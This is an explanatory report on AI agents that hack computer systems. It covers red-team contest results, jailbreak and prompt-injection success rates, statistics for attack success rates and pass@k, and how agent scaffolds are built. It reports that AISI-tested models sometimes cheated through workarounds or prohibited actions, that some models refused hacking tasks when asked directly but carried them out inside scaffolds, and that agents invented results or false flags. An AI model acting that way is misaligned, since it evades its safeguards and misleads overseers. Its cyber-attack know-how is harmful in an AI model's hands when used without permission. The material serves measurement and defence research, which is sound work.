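# AI agents that attack and defend computer systems: red-team results, shared design and controls

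## What offensive AI agents are and how their success is counted

An offensive AI agent is a language model inside a program that lets it look for weaknesses in a computer system and exploit them, choosing each step based on the results of the last. Security companies sell these agents, AI developers and government institutes test them, and criminals use them. The same agent can help a system's owner find weaknesses before an attacker does, or help someone break in without permission. Most claims about how capable these agents are and how tightly they should be controlled rest on success rates, which are easy to misread.

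In the spring of 2025, Gray Swan, an AI security company, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, invited the public to attack 22 language models working as agents with simulated tools. Over a month, almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get these agents to break their operators' rules. About 62,000 attempts succeeded, or roughly 3.4%. Gray Swan (2025) divided successes by attempts for each model and got rates between 1.47% and 6.49%.

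The paper that followed, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), reports quite different percentages from the same contest. Attackers obtained all 44 forbidden behaviours from the models, a rate of 100% when counted by behaviour. A breakdown by type of attack averages 12.7%, which must have been calculated differently, since it is nearly four times the plain ratio of successful attacks to attempts. The organisers also replayed some of the attacks that had already worked. With one try per behaviour, they obtained between 20% and 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model. With ten tries, they obtained nearly all of them on most models.

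The success rate depends on what is counted. It was 3.4% for an average attempt by an average contestant, and 100% for what a large, patient crowd could achieve in a month. People rather than agents made these attacks, but success is counted the same way for both. The contest is useful here as an example of that counting, but it is weak evidence about current models because the ones it tested are now old. In June 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported that its Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark for one of these kinds of attack.

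### Agents, flaws and targets

*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), a review of 274 papers, defines an agent as a system in which a language model plans, calls tools, acts on an outside environment and adapts to the results. The program around the model, called the scaffold, supplies the tools and memory and controls when the work continues and when it stops. A chatbot asked how to test a web server describes the test, while an agent runs it, reads the error message and tries something else.

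Agents differ in how much they may do without a person's approval. Shahriar and colleagues use four levels: at level 0 the system only recommends, at level 1 it assists a human operator, at level 2 it carries out parts of the work but waits for approval at critical points, and at level 3 it plans and acts from start to finish with little or no human help. The level describes authority, so a level 1 assistant and a level 3 agent can run on the same model. The level also matters when counting successes, because a person who corrected the agent halfway through deserves some of the credit.

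A red team is a group of people, or a piece of software, authorized to attack a system to find its weaknesses. A defensive agent detects attacks, investigates them, repairs flaws or responds to an intruder. In this report, "offensive" describes what an agent does, whether or not it has permission, so a red team's agent and a criminal's agent are both offensive.

Security researchers call a capability dual use when it serves both protection and harm. Finding a vulnerability, for example, is the first step in both fixing and exploiting it. AISI had a range of advanced models spend two weeks looking for faulty settings on a staging copy of its own research platform, and its staff found and fixed several real ones. The developers also treat cybersecurity as dual use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models lists it among the "high-risk, dual-use domains" and describes two versions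 of one model, a general release that blocks certain security tasks and a more permissive one for vetted users.

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what the system's owner did not intend, and an exploit is a working way of using it. Publicly disclosed flaws usually get an identifier in a shared catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, and each entry is called a "CVE". A one-day vulnerability is publicly known but may still be open because many owners have not yet installed the fix. A zero-day is a flaw not yet known to those who could fix it. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* points out that a model's success with a known flaw can reflect recall as well as reasoning, since its training data may have included a description of the flaw.

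Attacks on AI models include jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. A prompt injection is an input that gets an AI agent to follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. The injection is direct if the attacker types the instructions to the agent, and indirect if they are hidden in a web page, email or file that the agent will read while working. Indirect injections had an average success rate of 27.1% in the 2025 contest, compared with 5.7% for direct ones.

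Testing an agent on someone else's live network is risky, and it is illegal without the owner's permission, so much of the evidence comes from cyber ranges. AISI describes its ranges as simulated networks of machines, services and vulnerabilities, built by experts so that an attacker has to complete a chain of steps. A range tests a whole intrusion, while a benchmark of separate puzzles tests one skill at a time.

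### Scanners, fuzzers and prompt lists

Automated attack tools are much older than agents. A vulnerability scanner identifies the software and version running on each machine in a network and checks them against a database of known flaws. It reports any match, sometimes after confirming it with a harmless probe. A scanner checks quickly and thoroughly for the flaws listed in its database but misses nearly all others, and it does not detect when two minor flaws can be combined into a serious attack.

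Fuzzers look for uncatalogued flaws by feeding a program huge numbers of malformed inputs and recording the ones that make it crash. The better ones keep any input that reaches a new part of the code and vary it further. Someone then has to work out whether an attacker could exploit the crash. The rough equivalent for AI models is a script that sends a fixed list of attack prompts one by one, often ones that worked on an earlier model, while a second program grades the answers.

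These tools do not plan, and they change course only according to preset rules. They are still the natural baseline for an agent because many owners already run them, they cost very little per attempt, and the agent's contribution is whatever it finds beyond them. If an agent reports forty flaws on a network where a scanner would have reported thirty-eight, the agent has added two.

The baseline should also include plain repetition, which studies often leave out. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) took 160 test requests from an earlier evaluation of 17 jailbreak methods and sent each one, unaltered, 50 times to an older Meta model, Llama 2 7B Chat. For 83% of the requests, at least one of the 50 answers counted as a success. The best of the 17 methods had a reported success rate of 88% on that model, and most of the others were below 60%.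 The two experiments used different judges of success, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but repeated attempts may explain much of the success credited to the jailbreak methods.

### Success rates and repeated attempts

The attack success rate (ASR) is the number of successful attacks divided by the number tried, under a stated budget and definition of success. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the name is misleading, because many published rates measure the share of goals met, and a goal counts as met if any of several attempts works. Researchers can therefore raise the rate just by making more attempts at each goal.

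The arithmetic is short. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p and no attempt affects another. The chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If an agent has a 10% chance of success per attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once is 41% after 5 attempts, about 88% after 20 (because 0.9^20 is roughly 0.12), and above 99% after 50. A report could therefore give the same agent's success rate as 10% or 88%. The 88% is the relevant figure for an attacker who pays a few dollars per attempt and loses nothing by failing. If the defender would notice the first failure and shut the intruder out, the attacker's real chance is closer to 10%.

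Published comparisons have mixed single-attempt success rates with rates from many attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues examined one in which a jailbreak method scored 89% and its rival 31%. The original researchers had generated 392 responses to each request with the first method and picked the most promising, but generated only one with the second. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so the gap between the scores is hardly evidence of which method is better.

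Studies of agents often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. Researchers could estimate it by making exactly k attempts and checking for a success, but the answer would jump about from one trial to the next. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, a paper on OpenAI's early programming model Codex, gave a steadier method. Make a larger number of attempts n, count the successes c, and compute

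pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k recorded attempts that contain nothing but failures. Subtracting it from one leaves the share with at least one success, and the final score is the average over all the tasks.

Suppose an agent succeeds in 2 of 10 runs, and we want to estimate its pass@5, the chance that at least one of 5 attempts succeeds. There are 252 ways to pick 5 of the 10 runs, and 56 of them contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. A simpler formula uses the measured 20% success rate directly and gives 1 − (1 − 0.2)^5, or 67%. Chen and colleagues warn that this shortcut is biased, and with few runs its estimates are too low on average. The difference shrinks as the number of runs grows. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a pass@10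 of about 94% for 50 successes in 200 samples; the first method gives 94.8% and the shortcut 94.4%.

Pass@k doesn't measure how hard it is to recognise a successful attempt. Chen and colleagues had a version of Codex write 100 programs for each problem, and for 77.5% of the problems at least one program was correct. When they submitted only the program the model was most confident in, it was correct for 44.5%. An intruder can usually tell which attempt succeeded because it gives them access. A defender who has twenty reported vulnerabilities, only one of them real, always has to work out which one it is.

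### Why attempts are not independent

The 88% in the example holds only if all twenty attempts are independent and have the same chance of success. This is almost never true, partly because targets differ in difficulty. Codex solved 28.8% of its test problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred attempts each. If every problem had carried the same 28.8% chance and every attempt had been independent, a hundred attempts would have solved practically all of them.

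When some targets are easier than others, putting their average success rate into the formula always overstates the chance of success over repeated attempts. For three of the problems that Chen and colleagues print, the chance of solving them in a single attempt was 90%, 17% and 0.5%, an average of 36%. With 20 attempts, the formula turns that average into a chance of more than 99.9%. Calculated separately, the chances for the three problems are nearly 100%, 98% and 10%, an average of 69%. More attempts help most with targets of medium difficulty and do little for those that are close to impossible.

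Two systems with the same success rate on a single attempt can have very different rates after fifty, depending on how the chance of success is distributed across requests. When Chouldechova and colleagues changed the settings that control how much a model's answers vary, the single-attempt rate stayed near 20% across most of the range, but the rate for the best of 49 attempts rose considerably. Under the more varied settings, many requests became less likely to work, but more of them went from almost no chance of working to a small chance, which becomes a large one over 49 attempts.

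Attempts at a single target are also correlated, because they share the same model with the same gaps in its knowledge. If the agent misreads a system once because it lacks some fact, it will probably misread it the next nineteen times. An agent that keeps notes from earlier failures, however, improves as it goes, as did the contestants of 2025, who got feedback in real time. If there is a live defender, a failed attempt can raise an alarm and make the attacker lose access it had already gained. Together, these effects can make success over many attempts more or less likely than a formula applied to one attempt would predict, which is a good reason to prefer twenty recorded attempts.

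### What a dozen runs can establish

Runs against a whole network take hours and cost money, so tests of agents tend to include few runs. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that this OpenAI model got through AISI's hardest range in all 12 of its runs. That 100% success rate does not prove that the model would succeed every time.

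If the runs were independent, twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with any true success rate from about 74% to 100%. At a true rate of 80%, twelve straight successes would still happen about 7% of the time. At 73.5%, they would happen about 2.5% of the time, which is the conventional cutoff for the lower end of a 95% interval (the twelfth root of 0.025 is 0.735).

The range is wider when results are mixed. Six successes in ten runs are consistent with a success rate of anywhere from about 26% to 88%, by the same exact method (Clopper-Pearson). Another agent with eight successes in ten would have a range of 44% to 97%, so ranking it above the first would reflect noise. An agent that fails all ten runs may still have up to a 31% chance of success per run.

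Many evaluations calculate the margin of error with a textbook formula, 1.96 times the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the success rate and n is the number of runs. When every run succeeds, p is 1 and the margin is zero. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) object that a zero margin wrongly suggests certainty, and they show that the formula is also unreliable in other cases. They simulated 80,000 tests of 3 to 100 questions each, with known true success rates. Even at 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or an older formula by Wilson, which gives about 31% to 83% for six successes in ten runs. They consider the exact method somewhat too cautious, but that seems tolerable for a security decision.

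None of these intervals accounts for uncertainty from the choice of target. Bowyer and colleagues discuss clustered questions, such as several questions about one passage of text, whose answers are correlated and so provide less evidence than the same number of independent answers. Repeated runs on one cyber range are an extreme case. Twelve runs on one network are good evidence of how the agent performs on that network, but they are closer to a sample of one for estimating how it would perform on networks in general.

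### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues liken careless use of success rates to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. No sample size would make that comparison valid. For attacks on computer systems, seven things must match before one success rate can be called higher than another.

- The targets. Old flaws with public write-ups are easier than new ones, and some test sets contain items that do not belong. In one set of prompts that supposedly broke OpenAI's rules on political activity, Chouldechova and colleagues found one clear violation in ten.
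- The starting access. An agent that begins with a foothold inside the network has skipped a stage. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a setup error gave the model a head start in the AISI test.
- The information given. Shahriar and colleagues distinguish black-box access, where the attacker can only send inputs and watch the outputs, from grey-box access with partial knowledge of the system and white-box access to a model's internals. A written description of the flaw is a large hint as well.
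- The budget in money, time and tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated the length of task that models can handle at 80% reliability with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. A different limit could give a different length.
- The number of attempts, and whether the rate counts each attempt or the best of several.
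- The judge of success, which may be a person, a program or another language model.
- The defences switched on. This covers both the target's protections and the safeguards of the attacking model, meaning the refusal training, filters and account checks that are supposed to stop it from helping with harmful requests. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that the institute disabled the models' cyber safeguards for the test.

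Of these the judge is probably the easiest to overlook. If a judge recognises a share T of the real successes and wrongly accepts a share F of the failures, and the true success rate is α, then the measured rate will on average be

T × α + F × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues show how a judge that is equally accurate on two systems can still make one look much weaker than the other. In their example, attackers truly break each system half the time and the judge is right in 80% of cases on each, but the measured success rates are 60% and 46%. These figures imply that the judge catches 90% of the successes on the first system and wrongly counts 30% of the failures as successes, compared with 76% and 16% on the second.

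Changing the judge has reversed which of two models looked more vulnerable to an attack. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study that scored an attack on two Claude models with two different judges. The attack's success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% with ChatGPT as the judge.

Hacking tests usually avoid such disputes by hiding a secret string, a "flag", in the target and counting an attack as successful when the agent produces it. But an agent can get the same flag through a shortcut in the test setup as through a real exploit, so somebody has to read the records of the runs before trusting the count. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes an AISI study of five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, all of which at times left the intended path for workarounds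 or actions that the rules prohibited.

### Test targets and real break-ins

A success rate on chosen targets does not measure how often an agent would breach real companies, even when the testers have done everything right, because somebody picked or built the targets and often made sure that a way in existed. The vulnerabilities in AISI's ranges form a chain of steps, although the institute recently broke with its usual practice by planting no route through Zero Energy, its hardest range. A real company may have no usable path on the day of an attack, or it may have many.

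According to AISI, its earlier ranges also lacked active defenders and defensive tooling, and agents faced no penalty for setting off alerts. Zero Energy has stronger security controls, but Thesis9 notes that there was still no security team watching. On a monitored network, defenders could notice the alerts and stop the attack in the first hour.

Counts of flaws found in real software have a different weakness, because some of the flaws may be of little use to an attacker. Irregular notes that the flawed code may never run in the configuration people use, an attacker's input may not reach it, or the flaw may not combine with others into a significant attack. Such finds are strong evidence of skill because nobody planted the flaws, but they also depend on luck and on which software the researchers chose, and another team cannot repeat them as a fixed test.

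Estimating a real breach rate would also require a representative sample of organisations with their usual defences running, and a full count of the attempts against them. Some victims disclose break-ins, but hardly anyone counts failed attempts. Attackers also choose their victims, often weakly defended ones, and the number of organisations they get into depends on how many they try. An agent that succeeds against one company in a hundred would break into five hundred if run against fifty thousand, even though its success rate looks harmless in a benchmark table.

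## How an offensive agent works, part by part

An offensive agent works in a loop, which Shahriar and colleagues divide into eight stages. An agent testing an online shop can illustrate them.

In perception, the agent turns its instructions, such as the shop's address and the limits of the test, into a working description of the task. Retrieval adds material from its notes or a library of documents. In reasoning, the agent draws conclusions from both, for example that the login page runs on outdated software, and in planning it breaks the goal into ordered sub-tasks. It then chooses one tool and how to use it (action selection), runs the tool (execution), and reads the output (observation). In reflection, it checks whether the step worked and whether this line of attack deserves more time, and it uses the answers in the next round of reasoning.

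Simple agents skip planning and reflection. Agents that plan may choose, act and observe dozens of times within a single plan. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues, 2026) describes three main parts that 12 popular open-source agents generally share. An orchestrator runs the loop and keeps the records. A worker, usually an isolated Linux system with security tools, runs the commands and is typically the only part that interacts with the target. A front end lets the operator give instructions and read reports. Nine of the 12 can divide the work among several agents.

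### Planner and executor

In a monolithic design, one agent plans and acts in a single chain of reasoning. A planner-executor design gives those jobs to separate agents, which often run the same model with different instructions. *Cochise* (Happe and Cito, 2026) presents a deliberately small example for penetration testing (the authorised hacking that red teams do), written in 630 lines of code.

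Cochise's planner takes in a task list, a summary of the last task and a record of findings such as captured accounts, and outputs one task with a concrete goal. The executor issues commands to carry out that task, uses error messages to correct its mistakes, and returns a summary when it judges the task done or runs out of rounds. The scaffold then discards the executor and its working memory and starts a new executor for the next task.

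This keeps costs down, because hours of command output would otherwise pile up in the context, the text the model processes at each step. It also stops errors in one executor's context from carrying over to the next. But any detail the summary leaves out is lost, and changes to the target remain when the executor is reset. If one executor locks an account by guessing passwords, the account stays locked for the next.

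Much of the evidence on how these parts fail comes from *Hackers or Hallucinators?* by Peng, Li and colleagues (2026). They ran 13 open-source scaffolds on the same 22 web hacking challenges and spent four months reading the logs. Some planners started before the agent had looked at the target, and produced steps so general that the developers could have written them into the instructions. Another planner relied on information from a fixed script that never searched for hidden directories, so the planner never considered them. In one scaffold, three planners gave the executor conflicting advice at the same time. In another, the executor reported so little after a failure that the planner gave it nearly the same task again.

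Better engineering fixes only some of these failures. In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 28 systems and tested five of them. They separate failures caused by missing tools or poor instructions, which developers can readily fix, from failures of planning and record-keeping, which persist however good the tools are. They attribute the persistent failures to agents having no running estimate of how hard a task is. Without one, an agent can't easily tell a path that needs two more tries from a dead end.

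### Memory

Memory stores findings, failed attempts and open tasks, and should return the relevant ones when the agent decides what to do next. This was already the main difficulty in 2023, when models could use hacking tools but lost track of long jobs. *PentestGPT*, a system from that year, split the work among three modules: one kept the overall plan, one turned its steps into commands, and one condensed the output. It stored the plan as a tree-shaped to-do list, which Cochise's planner also uses by default. A person worked alongside the model. *PentestGPT* (2023) reports that GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Google's Bard each completed at least one full penetration test, but that harder targets still needed human experts.

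Later systems have lost or failed to use earlier findings in many ways. One scaffold in the comparison by Peng and colleagues compressed its history whenever it passed 6,400 tokens, which removed early clues before the agent had followed them up. Another kept only the last ten messages, and its developers had written a tool for saving findings but had not connected it to any agent. A third agent wrote notes regularly but read them back in only two of its logs, once to summarize its work at the end and once when the notes misled it.

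The LuaN1aoAgent scaffold did best on the hard challenges but earned only 15 of the 40 available points. It kept one graph of tasks and another of causes, which recorded what the agent had established and what followed from it.

### Tools and stored knowledge

The tool interface runs the action the model chose and returns the result as text. Too much text can overflow the agent's context, as the unfiltered output of a fuzzer did in one run. Too little can leave the agent without the information it needs to correct a failed attempt. One scaffold made its agent test every idea through a script instead of a terminal, and recorded a failed attempt only as "blocked". A plain coding agent working in a terminal kept the target's actual reply, which indicated what the target had rejected and therefore what to change.

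Some scaffolds also come with a library of attack knowledge, but this doesn't guarantee better results. Peng and colleagues removed the library from six scaffolds, and four then scored higher. The largest gain, from 42 points to 57, came in a scaffold whose stored example passwords had kept the agent guessing similar ones at the login page. Without the examples, it found the right password. The smaller differences may be noise, since each scaffold had only two tries at each challenge.

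### Checking success

A validator checks the evidence for a claimed success and accepts or rejects the claim. For example, the web-testing agent MAPTA has a separate verifier that reproduces each exploit in an isolated copy before reporting it. Many agents have no validator, so the model judges its own work.

Eight of the 13 scaffolds in the comparison by Peng and colleagues produced a false flag on at least one challenge, usually by mistaking a similar-looking string for the secret one. Stronger models made the same mistake. In a competition the organisers reject a false flag, but in a real test the agent might stop and report a break-in that never happened. A model can also invent the observation stage, writing an action and its supposed result in a single answer without running anything. Peng and colleagues cite a study in which this affected up to 38.4% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's runs on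 one set of puzzles. That model is now old, but the risk of invented results is why a validator should check the target itself rather than the agent's account of it.

### Why attack suits the loop

A successful exploit gives access, so the agent can detect success and keep trying until an exploit works. The benefit of retrying compounds over a long attack. Suppose a break-in takes ten steps and the agent completes each one 90% of the time. Without retries, it completes all ten 35% of the time. If it detects each failure and can retry once with the same odds, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the whole attack succeeds 90% of the time.

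Research has concentrated on the stages where this feedback is quickest. Shahriar and colleagues counted 52 papers on agents that discover vulnerabilities and 50 on exploiting them, but only 13 on what follows a break-in, three on removing data and two on keeping access. They suspect ethical concerns and the difficulty of staying hidden for long periods contribute to this gap.

A scanner gets the same replies from a target as an agent does but makes little use of them. If a page returns an unexpected error, a scanner with no rule for it moves on to the next check, while an agent can use the wording to choose its next test. Happe and Cito (2025), in *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing*, add that a failed attack can change the network, for instance by crashing a server. A rule-based tool needs explicit instructions to discard outdated information about the network, whereas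 a language model can often ignore what no longer applies.

An agent gets a weaker signal of progress in the middle of an attack. A failed attempt rarely shows whether the flaw is absent or the attempt was poorly executed, and a minor flaw may look useless until the agent finds a second one to combine it with. Peng and colleagues examined runs on a challenge that required combining several flaws, and only about 17% completed the chain.

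### A worked example: HPTSA

HPTSA (hierarchical planning and task-specific agents) is a team of agents that attacks websites. Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues built it because a single agent that had started on one kind of flaw had difficulty backing out and trying another (*Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, 2024).

A planner explores the site and decides which pages and kinds of flaw to focus on. A team manager chooses which specialist to send, reads the results of earlier runs, and can send the same specialist again with more detailed instructions. Of the six specialists, four each handle one common class of web flaw, one operates a scanner called ZAP, and one is a generalist. They all have a browser, a terminal and file tools, and Zhu and colleagues gave them five or six documents on their subject.

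The test set was 14 real flaws in open-source web software, all published after the training cutoff of the GPT-4 version used. The flaws were public, but the agent had no description of them, so they were zero-days only to the agent. The researchers rebuilt the vulnerable software in an isolated environment, kept only flaws they could exploit by hand, and read the run logs to confirm each success.

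With GPT-4, HPTSA had a pass@5 of 42% and succeeded in 18% of single attempts. Its single-attempt rate was 4.3 times that of a lone GPT-4 agent without a description of the flaw, but its pass@5 was only twice as high. A lone agent given the description reached about 1.8 times HPTSA's pass@5. ZAP and Metasploit, tested as conventional scanners, exploited nothing. Metasploit's failure is unsurprising because it is mainly a library of ready-made exploits for known flaws. ZAP's failure is more informative because it also probes sites for general classes of flaw.

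In one attack on a small content-management system, the manager sent the same specialist three times. The first run logged in and stopped, the second found a flaw of the right class but not the one in the test set, and the third found that one. A second specialist then failed three times, but its reports helped direct the next specialist to the administration pages, where it succeeded on its first run. HPTSA failed completely on a ticketing system whose vulnerable address appeared nowhere on the site or in its public documentation.

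Zhu and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed. The single-attempt success rate fell by a factor of 2.1 when they replaced the specialists with one generic agent, and by the same factor when they removed the documents. It fell by a factor of 13 when they removed the hierarchy and dispatched specialists at random.

These ratios rest on very few successes. They are consistent with five attempts at each of the 14 flaws, with the full team succeeding in 13 of 70 attempts, the lone agent in three and the team without its hierarchy in one. If those counts are right, the full team exploited six of the 14 flaws, which is compatible with a true rate between 18% and 71%. The team without its hierarchy, which chose specialists at random, did worse than the lone agent, so the 13-fold drop mostly reflects the harm done by sending the wrong specialist.

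A run of HPTSA cost $4.39 at the prices of the time, which works out to about $24 per success. Zhu and colleagues estimate that a human expert would cost $75, assuming an hour and a half of work at $50 an hour, and caution that their figures do not cover the full cost of a real attack. The average also doesn't show what a success would cost for the flaws HPTSA never exploited, which remains unknown.

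### Scaffold or model?

Shahriar and colleagues conclude that the power of offensive agents comes from the scaffold rather than the underlying model. They point to HPTSA's 4.3-fold gain and 13-fold loss, and to models that refuse a hacking task when asked directly but carry it out inside a scaffold. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) reports that models that had refused in other scaffolds did not refuse in ARTEMIS, a multi-agent system. But such cases are evidence about willingness rather than ability, because a model that complies after a change of scaffold already had the ability.

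The HPTSA experiment counts against the claim. When Zhu and colleagues kept the scaffold but replaced GPT-4 with two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, the agents exploited nothing. Some of the failures were refusals (31% for Llama), but the models also kept repeating the same wrong approach. The earlier *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites* (2024) likewise found that success fell to one flaw in 15 with the weaker GPT-3.5. Removing either the scaffold or the capable model eliminated most of the successes, so these experiments don't support crediting either one alone.

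Peng and colleagues varied both. With one model, DeepSeek-Chat v3.2, their 13 specialised scaffolds scored between 18 and 88 points out of a possible 130. Two ordinary coding agents with a terminal and short instructions scored 72 and 69, more than nine of the 13 scaffolds. The best scaffold scored 16 points more than the better of these two agents, and the worst, an automated descendant of PentestGPT, scored over 50 points less.

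They then ran five models in two of the better scaffolds:

| Model | XBow-Competition | CTFSOLVER |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 55 | 74 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner v3.2 | 68 | 91 |
| DeepSeek-Chat v3.2 | 77 | 88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94 | 84 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99 | 106 |

Switching from DeepSeek-Chat to Opus 4.6 added 22 points in one scaffold and 18 in the other, slightly more than the best scaffold had added to a plain agent. A single success on a hard challenge is worth five points, so small gaps mean little. It seems that a good scaffold and a better model helped about equally here, and that a bad scaffold could lower the score by more than either raised it.

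Combining scaffolds helps somewhat. In *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (2026), the best single scaffold solved 15 of 33 challenges with a fixed model, and several scaffolds that shared their findings solved 19.

Results from ordinary programming tasks suggest that the scaffold's influence may be shrinking. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, reports that the older GPT-4o scored 23% in one scaffold and 39% in another. The model also needed a lot of help in a 2024 hacking test such as HPTSA's. By contrast, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three recent open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 coding tasks and found that the choice of scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in success, while the choice of model explained 2.7%. The scaffold had more effect on token use, with one model using twice as many tokens per solved task in one scaffold as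 in another. Both percentages would probably have been larger with a wider range of models and scaffolds, and results from coding may not apply to hacking.

Newer models have also made large gains on hacking tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded on 63% of its easy challenges, against 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and on 39% of its hard ones, against 17%. If both models ran in comparable scaffolds, most of that gain comes from the model itself. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that a newer Claude Mythos was the first model to complete every attack then in AISI's set of simulated networks.

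Happe and Cito argue that the model matters more than the scaffold. In their 2025 paper, they argue that penetration testing is largely pattern-matching, that company networks resemble one another, and that general models have already learned what they need from public write-ups of past attacks. In *Cochise*, they report that simpler scaffolds with better models replaced complex ones in their own research over several years. Their 630-line program took over all three sections of a practice company network in three of five runs each with Claude Opus 4.7 and the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash.

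But they don't conclude that scaffolds are useless. In pilot runs, an even simpler scaffold with no means of managing a long attack broke into the same network but got no further. They also cite evidence that extra structure helps smaller models, and they admit that pretrained models are unreliable, since OpenAI's o3 found a particular flaw in the Linux kernel in only 8 of 100 runs. Deng and colleagues found that planning failures persist across models, which also suggests that scaffolds can be useful.

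The survey's claim is therefore too strong. Most of the skill comes from the model, and the scaffold determines how much of it the model can still use during a long attack. A low score in one scaffold is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks the skill. GPT-5.2 came last in both columns of the table, partly because XBow-Competition treats any turn without a tool call as the end of the job. On some challenges, the model paused to summarise after about 20 of its 100 rounds, and the scaffold ended the run.

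## Agents compared with scanners and human testers

The best-known comparison of an AI agent with older tools is *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, April 2024). The researchers rebuilt 15 publicly known flaws in an isolated environment, including some in websites, Python packages and container software. They gave a GPT-4 agent a browser, a terminal, web search and the public description of each flaw. With five tries per flaw, the agent exploited 13 of the 15, or 87%. Nine other models in the same 91-line scaffold exploited none, and the scanners ZAP and Metasploit also failed on all 15.

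The scanners' 0% success rate is a weak baseline. Fang and colleagues could not run them on several of the targets, such as the Python packages, and they note that neither tool can exploit a flaw autonomously. The agent was also given a description of each flaw, while a scanner has to find the flaw first. The agent's 87% success rate counts every flaw it exploited at least once in five attempts, and in single runs it succeeded 40% of the time. Recall from training data probably doesn't explain the result, since the agent exploited nine of the 11 flaws that became public after GPT-4's training data ended, though it could have found write-ups on the web.

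When the researchers withheld the descriptions, the agent exploited only one of the 15 flaws (7%). They conclude that it was much better at exploiting flaws than at finding them. But the descriptions seem to have helped with both, because without them the agent identified the right flaw in five cases and exploited only one of those. Later that year, HPTSA's team of agents, also working without descriptions and with five tries per flaw, exploited 42% of a similar set.

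People use results like these to argue that agents succeed more often than scanners or human testers, that each success costs less, and that the person running the attack needs less skill. A study can be good evidence for one of these claims without supporting the others.

### Known flaws on a larger scale

CVE-Genie uses similar information to the 2024 agent but was tested on far more flaws. In *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits*, Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) ran it on 841 flaws published between June 2024 and May 2025, after the training cutoff of the two OpenAI models it used, o3 and o4-mini. For each flaw, CVE-Genie collects the description, the developers' fix and any security advisory. It then rebuilds the vulnerable software, writes an exploit, and writes a test to confirm the exploit works. It completed every step for 428 flaws, or 51%, in up to three rounds,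 with a cap of $5 and 45 minutes per flaw. No sample exploit was available for 231 of the 428.

CVE-Genie reproduced 73% of the flaws in libraries, 45% in web applications and 18% in desktop programs. It works only through a command line, so it cannot click through a graphical interface. It also had trouble getting the software to run. In an earlier trial with 60 flaws, the best model set up the right software for 32, and the system produced valid exploits for 16 of those. An attacker targeting a live server doesn't have to set up the software, so the 51% may understate the danger in that respect. But an attacker may not have the source code, which CVE-Genie always had.

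Ullah and colleagues also tested the system with less information. They took 15 flaws that it reproduced reliably with everything available, and gave it only the description of each, which is what the 2024 agent had. It still reproduced nine. They did not run a scanner or a human tester on any of these flaws, so the study shows that agents can reproduce known flaws in bulk, but not that they do it more often than people would.

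In *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems*, Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave their agent only the target's network address. They built 300 servers around 30 known flaws, each of which lets an attacker run code on the machine. Every server had one vulnerable service, plus either one or three services with no known flaws. The researchers tested 19 models and set limits such as 40 minutes or 40 steps per try. They counted a server as breached if the agent gained control of it in any of three tries.

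The lowest success rate was 10.7%, for the open-weight Qwen2.5-72B on servers with three extra services. The highest was 69.3%, for Gemini 3 Pro Preview on servers with one. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 68%. The extra services made little difference to most models.

The 300 servers are ten variations on each of 30 flaws, so the results are less precise than they would be with 300 separate flaws. If the best model could exploit about 21 of the 30, its true rate on flaws of this kind could be from 51% to 85%. All 19 models date from 2025 or earlier. Models with greater general ability succeeded more often (on the simpler servers, the correlation between success and scores on a broad benchmark was 0.89), so today's models would probably do better.

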